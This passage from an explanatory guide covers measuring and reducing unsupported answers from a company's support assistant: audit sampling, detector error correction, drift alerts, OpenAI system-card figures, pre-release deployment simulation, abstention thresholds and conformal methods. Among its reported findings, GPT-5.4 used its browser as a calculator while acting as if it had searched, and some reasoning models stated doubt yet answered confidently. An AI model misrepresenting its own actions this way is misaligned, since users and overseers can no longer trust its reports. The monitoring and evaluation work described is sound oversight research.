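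Measuring the false positive rate accurately enough takes a lot of labelling. If the company tests the detector on 400 supported answers and it flags 20, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3.3% and 7.6%. The estimated share of unsupported answers could then range from about 0.5% to 6%. A rate from a vendor's benchmark is even less reliable, since detectors behave differently on different text.

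The number of flags also varies by chance from day to day, so even if the company knew both rates exactly, an estimate from one day's 10,000 answers would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

### Auditing a random sample

The company can avoid the formula by having people check a random sample of all its answers. Reviewers need the question, the logged context and tool results, the reply, and the written rule for what counts as unsupported. They shouldn't see the detector's verdict, because it could influence theirs. The share of answers they mark as unsupported directly estimates the rate.

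A small sample gives a rough estimate, so the company should report a confidence interval with it. The Wilson interval works well for rare events. If reviewers find *k* unsupported answers among *n*, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the company repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Each audit in this table finds exactly 4%:

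| Answers checked | Unsupported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 400 | 16 | 2.5% to 6.4% |
| 1,600 | 64 | 3.1% to 5.1% |
| 6,400 | 256 | 3.5% to 4.5% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires auditing about four times as many answers. At three minutes per answer, auditing 400 takes 20 hours and auditing 1,600 takes 80. A company that audits 400 answers a month therefore can't tell whether a change from 4% to 3% is real, but it can tell whether the rate is closer to 4% or 15%, which may be enough to decide whether the assistant should be answering at all.

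If reviewers find no unsupported answers in a sample of *n*, the upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3/*n*. Finding none in 400 answers, for example, is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, not for reviewers' mistakes. When unsupported answers are rare, reviewers' false alarms matter most, as a detector's do. If reviewers catch 90% of the unsupported answers but wrongly reject 2% of the good ones, an audit of traffic with a true rate of 4% will give about 5.5% on average. Having a second person independently label part of the sample shows how often reviewers disagree, and the disagreements usually reveal which part of the written rule is unclear.

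Answers can also go wrong in batches. If 300 customers ask about the same recalled kettle on one day and the assistant gives them all the same invented advice, those 300 errors have one cause. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. It is better to spread the sample over several weeks and record which answers share a question or a source document.

### Checking more of the flagged answers

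A random sample of 400 contains only about 32 flagged answers, so reviewers spend most of their time on answers that are almost certainly fine. To learn more from the same work, the company can sample flagged and unflagged answers separately and weight each group by its share of the traffic. Suppose the reviewers check 200 from each group:

| Group | Share of traffic | Checked | Unsupported | Rate in group | Contribution to the total |
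|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.08 × 40% = 3.2% |
| Not flagged | 92% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.92 × 1% = 0.9% |

The estimate is 4.1%. Someone who forgot the weights and divided 82 by 400 would report 20.5%, five times the true rate.

With samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers from groups that make up shares *W*₁ and *W*₂ of the traffic, the approximate margin is:

1.96 × √[*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

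With the true rates in the two groups, this comes to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 400 answers. The company would have to check about 870 answers to get down to 1.3 points with simple random sampling.

Checking even more flagged answers wouldn't help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 80 unsupported answers among the 9,200 that the detector didn't flag. One more unsupported answer in the unflagged sample raises the estimate by 0.46 points, compared with 0.04 points in the flagged sample. The best split of 400 checks is about 125 flagged and 275 unflagged, which reduces the margin of error slightly further, to 1.2 points.

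The unflagged sample can also contain no bad answers by chance. With 80 bad answers among 9,200, this happens in about one in six samples of 200. The estimate is then 3.2%, and the margin of error is calculated as if the detector were known to have missed nothing. Combining several weeks of audits makes this much less likely. If no unflagged answers are audited, the detector's misses can't be measured, and no weighting can correct for them.

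The same audit measures the detector on real traffic. If 40% of the 800 flags are right, about 480 are wrong, which gives a false positive rate of 5.0%, with a range of roughly 4.4% to 5.6%. This is much more precise than the test on 400 supported answers, because the company already knows the total number of flags and only has to estimate how many are wrong. Recall is 78%, but that estimate is based on only two answers in the unflagged sample. The correction formula isn't very sensitive to recall, so the company can still use these rates to estimate the daily figure between audits.

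### Alerts that distinguish a worse assistant from different questions

Between audits, the flag rate is still useful for detecting changes. A daily count that averages 800 flags would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 27. If the company sets its alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 881 flags, chance will trigger it about once in two years. With a separate alarm for each of 20 topics, the company will get a false alarm about every five weeks.

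This alarm detects only fairly large problems. The extra 81 flags correspond to about 108 more unsupported answers, or a rise from 4% to 5.1%. By combining a week of traffic, the company could detect a rise of about 0.4 percentage points, but only after a week of worse answers.

Real traffic varies more than these calculations suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The median variation in these rates during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's instructions. A company should therefore base its alarm limits on how much its own flag rate varied in earlier weeks.

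An increase may also mean only that customers are asking different questions. Suppose the assistant normally gets 8,000 questions a day about delivery and returns and 2,000 technical ones:

| Day | Delivery and returns | Technical | Overall rate | Rate with the usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8,000 questions, 2.5% unsupported | 2,000 questions, 10% unsupported | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| After the launch of a new oven | 6,000 questions, 2.5% unsupported | 4,000 questions, 10% unsupported | 5.5% | 4.0% |
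| After a faulty update to the returns pages | 8,000 questions, 4.4% unsupported | 2,000 questions, 10% unsupported | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The last column applies the usual shares of 80% and 20% to that day's rates. After the oven launch, this gives 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.0%, so the assistant is no worse at either kind of question. Customers still receive 150 more unsupported answers a day than before. Undoing a recent software change won't help them, but better technical documents might.

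A change in the mix of topics can also distort the correction for the detector's errors. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 4% of good answers about delivery and returns and 9% of good technical ones, an average of about 5% on a usual day. After the oven launch, the average rises to 5.9%. If the company kept using 5%, its corrected estimate would be about 6.6% when the true rate was 5.5%. It should apply the formula to each topic separately if the audits include enough answers from each.

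Adjusting for topic doesn't help if the questions within a topic become harder, as they might if the new oven has an unusual control panel. The company can test for this by saving a fixed set of old questions and having the current assistant answer them again each week. It should also save some old answers and have the detector score those again, in case an update to the judge model has changed its verdicts. The combination of results narrows down the cause:

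| What changed | Flag rate in live traffic | Flag rate with the usual mix | Old questions answered again | Old answers scored again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Difficulty within a topic | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| The assistant or its documents | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| The detector | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

"Same" here means within the usual variation. The weekly set can include canary questions, but the company should report them separately because they measure how often the assistant answers when it has no evidence.

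### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

Few companies publish error rates for ordinary use. OpenAI did so in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with web browsing turned on. A grading model, also with web access, then extracted the factual claims and looked for errors. OpenAI reported these results:

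| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, the model it replaced | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, the model it replaced | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These models are now old, but the measurements show several problems in estimating an error rate. The share of incorrect claims in the first column includes minor errors, which the second column leaves out. At about 7.5 claims per response and 4.5% incorrect, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one incorrect claim in every three responses, so the 4.8% in the second column doesn't mean that the other 95% of responses were free of errors. The rates also measure false claims rather than unsupported ones, because the grader checked claims against the web and not just the pages ChatGPT had retrieved.

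To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, so it considered the grader good enough to use. This may well be right, since people miss things when checking facts is tedious. Still, the test couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader failed to extract. A single agreement figure also doesn't provide the separate recall and false positive rate needed to correct the grader's results.

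The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates, because the same grader judged every model. False alarms that affect two models equally make an improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims was 65% smaller than o3's. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of the correct claims from both models, subtracting 2 percentage points from each flag rate gives a true reduction of about 77%. But a grader may reject more correct claims from one model than from the other, for example because one cites more obscure facts, and the comparison could then overstate or understate the improvement.

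The newest card with such figures for representative ChatGPT prompts appears to be GPT-5.2's, from December 2025. OpenAI again used a grader with web access and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5 Thinking's own 2025 card reported 4.5% and 4.8%, so the first rate fell by about three-quarters and the second rose by about half. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, the prompts, grader, settings or model version must have changed between the two cards, so a difference in rates across cards may come from the method rather than the model.

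Tests with realistic prompts may still use unrealistic settings. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of ChatGPT queries. It ran the test at maximum reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, but most people don't use ChatGPT at that setting. For the safety tests in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, OpenAI chose the lowest reasoning settings because they represent the vast majority of use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the later card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

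OpenAI's more recent factuality tests mostly use harder prompts. In the August card, OpenAI used three sets: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations that users had reported for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI states that these rates don't reflect how common errors are in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its factuality test, which uses only conversations that users reported. Difficult prompts are sensible for comparing models, because they produce enough errors to reveal a difference, but they can't provide the overall error rate.

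### Replaying past conversations through a new model

Audits and alerts measure an assistant that customers are already using. To estimate error rates before release, OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations through a new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
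2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of responses that the graders flag as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The random sample matters because it includes ordinary conversations in their usual proportions, which a set of difficult prompts does not. Because of the fifth step, the forecast can be tested, unlike most pre-release evaluations.

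The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those.

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller:

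error = max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

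The simulation predicts the direction of large changes better than it predicts exact rates. Among categories of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the previous one, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

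To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation. They then compared this result with a replay of the previous model's conversations to isolate the effect of users asking different things. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, such as from differences between the test software and the live system. Without the simulation errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users asked mattered less, though they suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce its effect.

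#### What a forecast of fabricated facts can show

Of the behaviours that OpenAI forecasts, fabricating facts is the closest to giving an unsupported answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attaches little importance to the predicted increases in misbehaviour, partly because fabricated facts were very rare overall and partly because the judge for that category is "known to have lower precision".

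Suppose a model fabricates facts in 20 of every 100,000 responses, and a judge catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 50 others. It flags 66 responses, of which only 16 contain fabrications. If a new model halves the true rate to 10, the judge will flag 58, so a 50% drop in fabrications will look like a 12% drop. The company can subtract the false flags only if it knows their rate very precisely, which would require people to check a large number of the judge's flags.

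OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one rather than with live traffic, so errors that affect both simulations equally partly cancel out. It uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two rates were the same. OpenAI counts a difference as significant when that probability is below 10%, without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change could look significant by chance.

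The card also gives a way to judge whether a simulated rate differs from a real one by more than chance. If graders flag *k*₁ responses in one sample and *k*₂ in an equally large one, then 90% of the time chance alone will keep the ratio of the two rates within a factor of:

*e*^(1.645/√*k*), where *k* = 1 / (1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂)

With 10 flags in each sample, *k* is 5 and the factor is about 2.1, so one sample could have twice as many flags as the other even if the true rates were the same. With 100 flags, the factor falls to about 1.26. Some of the differences for GPT-5.6's predecessor were too large to be due to chance, so the simulation still had errors of its own. OpenAI also couldn't fairly test its earlier forecasts for that model, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

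#### Using the method for a support assistant

The appliance company could use the same procedure before it switches to a new model. It would have the current model and the new one answer 10,000 recent questions from its log, then run the detector on both sets of answers. If it gives both models the logged context, any difference comes from the models. To test a new search system as well, it has to rerun the searches on the current documents, and the results will reflect both changes.

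A replayed answer must not trigger real actions, such as opening a second return or emailing another label. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a similar problem with coding agents, so they had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without this extra information, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. A support assistant needs a much simpler simulation. The software can return the logged result for an order lookup, and for an action such as opening a return, it can report success without doing anything.

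A company that has no logs yet could start with public conversations, but its estimates would be somewhat less accurate. When OpenAI's researchers replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The gap would probably be larger for a shop that sells coffee machines, because public conversations rarely include questions about one company's products.

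The size of the sample limits which problems a replay can find. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If the appliance company replayed 10,000 questions, it would have about a 37% chance of seeing no example of an error that affects one answer in 10,000. At the company's current volume, that error would still reach about one customer a day.

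## Deciding when the assistant should withhold an answer

Once a company can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, it has to decide how much risk to accept. Withholding doubtful answers protects some customers from bad advice, but it also denies others good answers.

### The answering rule

Suppose the company scores each right answer +1, each wrong answer −*k* and each abstention 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

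*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so the assistant should answer when this is at least 0, which means:

*p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + 1)

| Cost of a wrong answer, *k* | Answer if the chance of being right is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The company can set *k* separately for each topic. A wrong answer about the size of a coffee machine's water tank does a customer very little harm, but a wrong answer about the returns deadline may leave them unable to get a refund for the machine. If the assistant should answer only from company documents, the company should also count an unsupported answer as wrong, even if it is true.

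Abstaining usually costs something too, because the customer may give up or an employee may have to take over. If the fallback costs *h*, abstaining scores −*h*, and the threshold falls to:

*p* ≥ (*k* − *h*) / (*k* + 1)

Suppose a right answer is worth $2 to the company, a wrong one costs $8, and passing the customer to an employee costs $1. Dividing by $2 gives *k* = 4 and *h* = 0.5, so the threshold is 70% instead of 80%. If the fallback were as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold would be 0 and the assistant should always answer. If the employee usually solves the problem at little cost, the fallback is worth more than nothing, so *h* is negative and the threshold rises.

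The same rule determines whether to block the answers that a detector flags. The detector in the first example flagged 1,350 answers a day, of which 950 were good, so a flagged answer had a 70.4% chance of being good. With *k* = 4 and no penalty for using the fallback (*h* = 0), the company should block them all. With *h* = 0.5, the threshold falls to 70%, just below 70.4%, so the company should let them through. A company therefore needs a rough estimate of its fallback's penalty to decide whether this detector should block anything.

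### Error against coverage

To choose a threshold, the company needs to know how accurate the assistant's answers are at each confidence level. Suppose it tests the assistant on 100 hard questions, ranks the answers by a confidence score from one of the detectors described earlier, and divides them into five bands of 20. From the most to the least confident, the bands have 19, 18, 16, 12 and 7 right answers. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers. The scores use *k* = 4 and a free fallback.

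| Bands answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 20% | 19 | 1 | 5.0% | +15 |
| Top two | 40% | 37 | 3 | 7.5% | +25 |
| Top three | 60% | 53 | 7 | 11.7% | +25 |
| Top four | 80% | 65 | 15 | 18.8% | +5 |
| All five | 100% | 72 | 28 | 28.0% | −40 |

Answering everything scores −40, while answering only the top three bands scores +25. Withholding answers in the other two bands avoids 21 wrong answers but loses 19 right ones. Answers in the third band are right exactly 80% of the time, so including them doesn't change the score. If the fallback carries any penalty, the assistant should answer questions in that band.

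On a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, these results form a curve that rises slowly from 5% to 11.7% and then steeply to 28%. If the confidence score were useless, every band would have the same error rate, and the curve would be a flat line at 28%. A perfect score would rank all 72 right answers first, so its curve would stay at zero up to 72% coverage and then rise. All three curves end at the same point because the ranking doesn't matter when the assistant answers everything. The better of two detectors is the one with the lower curve at the coverage the company wants.

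To choose the right point on this curve, the company should apply the 80% threshold to each band separately, not to the average. The top four bands together have an error rate of 18.8%, which is below the 20% that the threshold seems to allow. But the fourth band's own error rate is 40%, and including it lowers the score from +25 to +5.

The threshold should also depend on measured accuracy, not on the model's reported confidence. Twenty answers per band are too few to measure accuracy well. If 16 of 20 are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The company would need several hundred labelled answers to set the threshold with any precision.

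### Testing whether the context is sufficient

An assistant may withhold an answer because its confidence score is low or because evidence is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines missing evidence in a way that a program can test before the model writes anything. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer follows from the retrieved text. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a number of days for a question about a deadline.

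Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate how a passage can be highly relevant to a question but insufficient to answer it. Their example question is which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but a highly relevant passage that explains what a 404 error means and lists its common causes is not.

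The sufficiency test needs only the question and the text, so it works on live traffic, unlike the entailment check, which also needs a finished answer. If the search for the coffee-machine question returns both last year's 28 days and this year's 14, with nothing to show which is current, the context is insufficient because it contradicts itself. Last year's policy alone would pass, because the definition was deliberately written to allow incorrect context.

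Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, then tested several automatic raters against those labels. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a prompt that included one worked example and told the model to break the question into steps before answering. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. An entailment model agreed only 83% of the time, even though it was given the reference answer. With so few examples, Gemini's true agreement rate could plausibly be between 87% and 96%.

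The study also measured how five models, all now old, behaved on these questions. There were only 63 questions with sufficient context and 52 without, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Sufficient context: declined | Sufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: declined | Insufficient context: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
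| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

How often a model declined to answer when the context was sufficient didn't predict how often it declined when the context was insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined most often when the context was sufficient and was rarely wrong there, but it gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions with insufficient context.

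Retrieved text can make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Part of that rise may be due to question difficulty, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the search failed, which are probably harder.

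#### Should insufficient context always block the answer?

Joren and colleagues advise against declining every question that has insufficient context. On three public question sets, leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by recalling the fact, combining it with a partial clue, or guessing between two options. They trained a simple logistic regression to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence, and withheld answers when the predicted risk of error exceeded a threshold. At the same coverage (the share of questions answered), this raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one set, and by more than 10 for Gemma at low coverage. On another set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label did not improve accuracy.

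The stricter rule is probably better for the appliance company. Its customers ask about its own policies, so when the assistant answers correctly from memory, it is mostly by luck. But the rater also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly rejected 7% of the contexts that did contain the answer, a strict rule would turn away about 700 customers a day. The company could search again after a rejection and decline to answer only if the second search also fails.

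Training a model to abstain is less predictable. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". They expected it to decline more often, but on one question set its rate of declining fell from 11.8% to between 1% and 2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. A separate check before the answer doesn't have this side effect, because it leaves the model unchanged.

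The design of the search also affects how well the model can tell that evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng et al., 2026) compared two agents that used the same model and could search repeatedly. One searched by combining keywords with similarity of meaning, which nearly always returns something. The other wrote exact keyword queries with operators such as AND and NOT, which can return nothing. For 400 questions from each of three sets, the researchers removed the passages that contained the answer. The agent with exact queries declined to answer 82.8% of these questions and answered 8.3% incorrectly, compared with 76.7% and 12.8% for the other agent. The remaining answers were correct despite the missing passages. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated empty results, which make it clearer that the evidence isn't there. On ordinary questions, the two agents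 were equally accurate when searching a large collection, but the agent with exact queries was slightly less accurate when searching small ones.

Google has built a sufficiency check into a commercial product. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* reports up to 34% higher accuracy than standard RAG. That figure covers a whole system of cooperating agents, so it doesn't show how much the check contributes.

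### Conformal methods

A company may instead want to guarantee that the assistant's error rate stays below some limit. Conformal methods offer this guarantee even if the model's confidence is not calibrated. They need a set of labelled questions, called the calibration set.

The basic version applies to questions with a fixed list of possible answers. For each of *n* calibration questions, the company gives the true answer a score that is higher the less probable the model found it. To limit errors to a share α, it then finds the threshold τ:

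τ = the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, counting from the lowest

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 questions and α = 10%, τ is the 91st lowest score. For a new question, the program keeps every answer that scores τ or less, and the true answer will be among them at least 90% of the time. The assistant can give the answer if only one remains and abstain if several do.

This doesn't work directly for free text. As *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains, a right answer can take many equivalent forms, so no program can score them all. The paper describes an alternative by Yadkori and colleagues that limits the probability that the assistant answers and is wrong. It relies on a technique called conformal risk control. In its usual form, the company chooses the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies:

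(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *w* is the number of wrong answers the assistant would give on the calibration set at that threshold. In the example with 100 questions and α = 10%, *w* can be at most 9. Answering questions in the top three bands gives 7 wrong answers, and adding the fourth band raises this to 15, so the assistant should answer only those in the top three.

The guarantee limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions, which is weaker than limiting them to 10% of the answers given. An assistant that answered only 10 of the 100 questions and got 9 of them wrong would satisfy it. The limit is also an average over all topics, so the assistant could have a 2% error rate on delivery and a 40% error rate on ovens.

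Most importantly, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new questions and the calibration questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. Launching a product or changing a policy breaks this assumption. The oven launch described earlier would break it, because the overall error rate rose even though the assistant was no worse at either kind of question.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying temperature and quantization. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and quantization stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models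 would be after the settings changed. A company should therefore recalibrate after any change to the model or its settings, including those that engineers make only to save money.

Some newer methods adjust the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares several of them on streams of 30,000 questions that switch from one question set to another partway through or alternate between the two. These methods need feedback on whether answers were right. A support assistant gets little feedback, since most customers don't report errors and nobody can report an error in a withheld answer. For the appliance company, a threshold based on regular audits is probably more practical.

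### Why models guess

An assistant needs an external rule for withholding answers partly because models tend not to abstain on their own. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this tendency comes from how developers train and test models.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn almost perfectly. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen the fact can only produce a plausible guess. In an earlier version of the paper, OpenAI argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

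Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the answering rule with *k* = 0, so the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention could still score lower than an answer with invented facts. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

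OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but gpt-5-thinking-mini leads with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of one point (*k* = 1), gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, so even the more cautious model would have done better by declining every question.

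Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state their penalties, an approach they call an open rubric. The 2025 version suggests adding an instruction to answer only above a confidence of *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for mistakes. This reverses the answering rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold, so a threshold of 80% gives a penalty of 4. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A good model would abstain more when the stated penalty is higher, and a test could check this. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

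#### Replies to the argument

Wei Xing's Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but argues that developers of consumer products have little reason to adopt the proposal, because users prefer confident answers to abstentions and estimating uncertainty takes extra computing. This objection is mainly about business incentives. In the answering rule, users' dislike of abstentions raises *h*, which lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it unless an abstention is as bad as a wrong answer. A shop that has to honour or refund what its assistant promises has a much higher *k* than a chatbot that answers trivia.

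Models may be unable to recognise when they should abstain, however developers score them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others had false premises, depended on opinion or recent events, or lacked a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it also gave a partial answer.

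Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones from the same family. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with their earlier versions, and found that this training made abstention worse by 24% on average. The reasoning models often filled in details missing from the question. A carefully written instruction helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it didn't fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

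Some of their own evidence fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation better. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. In another family of models, abstention got worse during the training stage that rewards only answers a program can verify as correct, as one would expect if the scoring were the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the difference. So at least some of the problem seems to come from what training rewards rather than from an inability to detect unanswerable questions.

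The AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some later models do much better on simple cases. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The larger gpt-5 made up answers 2.5% of the time, so size again didn't guarantee caution. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't show which model has the best judgement.

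OpenAI's paper notes that its argument also applies to assistants with search, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. It also acknowledges that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out responses such as hedging or asking a question, and that they treat all errors as equally serious.

### Canary questions

In their canary study, Do Rosario and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to three commercial products in August 2026. The products were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time when they answered, but they answered 16.7% to 98.1% of the time when the documents lacked the answer. The study also shows how the penalty changes the ranking.

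The researchers gave OpenAI's, Google's and CustomGPT.ai's products the same 1,000 documents and the same 1,000 questions three times. They scored each response with the answering rule and counted every answer to a canary question as wrong, even if it was true. The table shows the average score per question. The first row shows ordinary accuracy, without the canary adjustment.

| Penalty *k* | Threshold | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | CustomGPT.ai |
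|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
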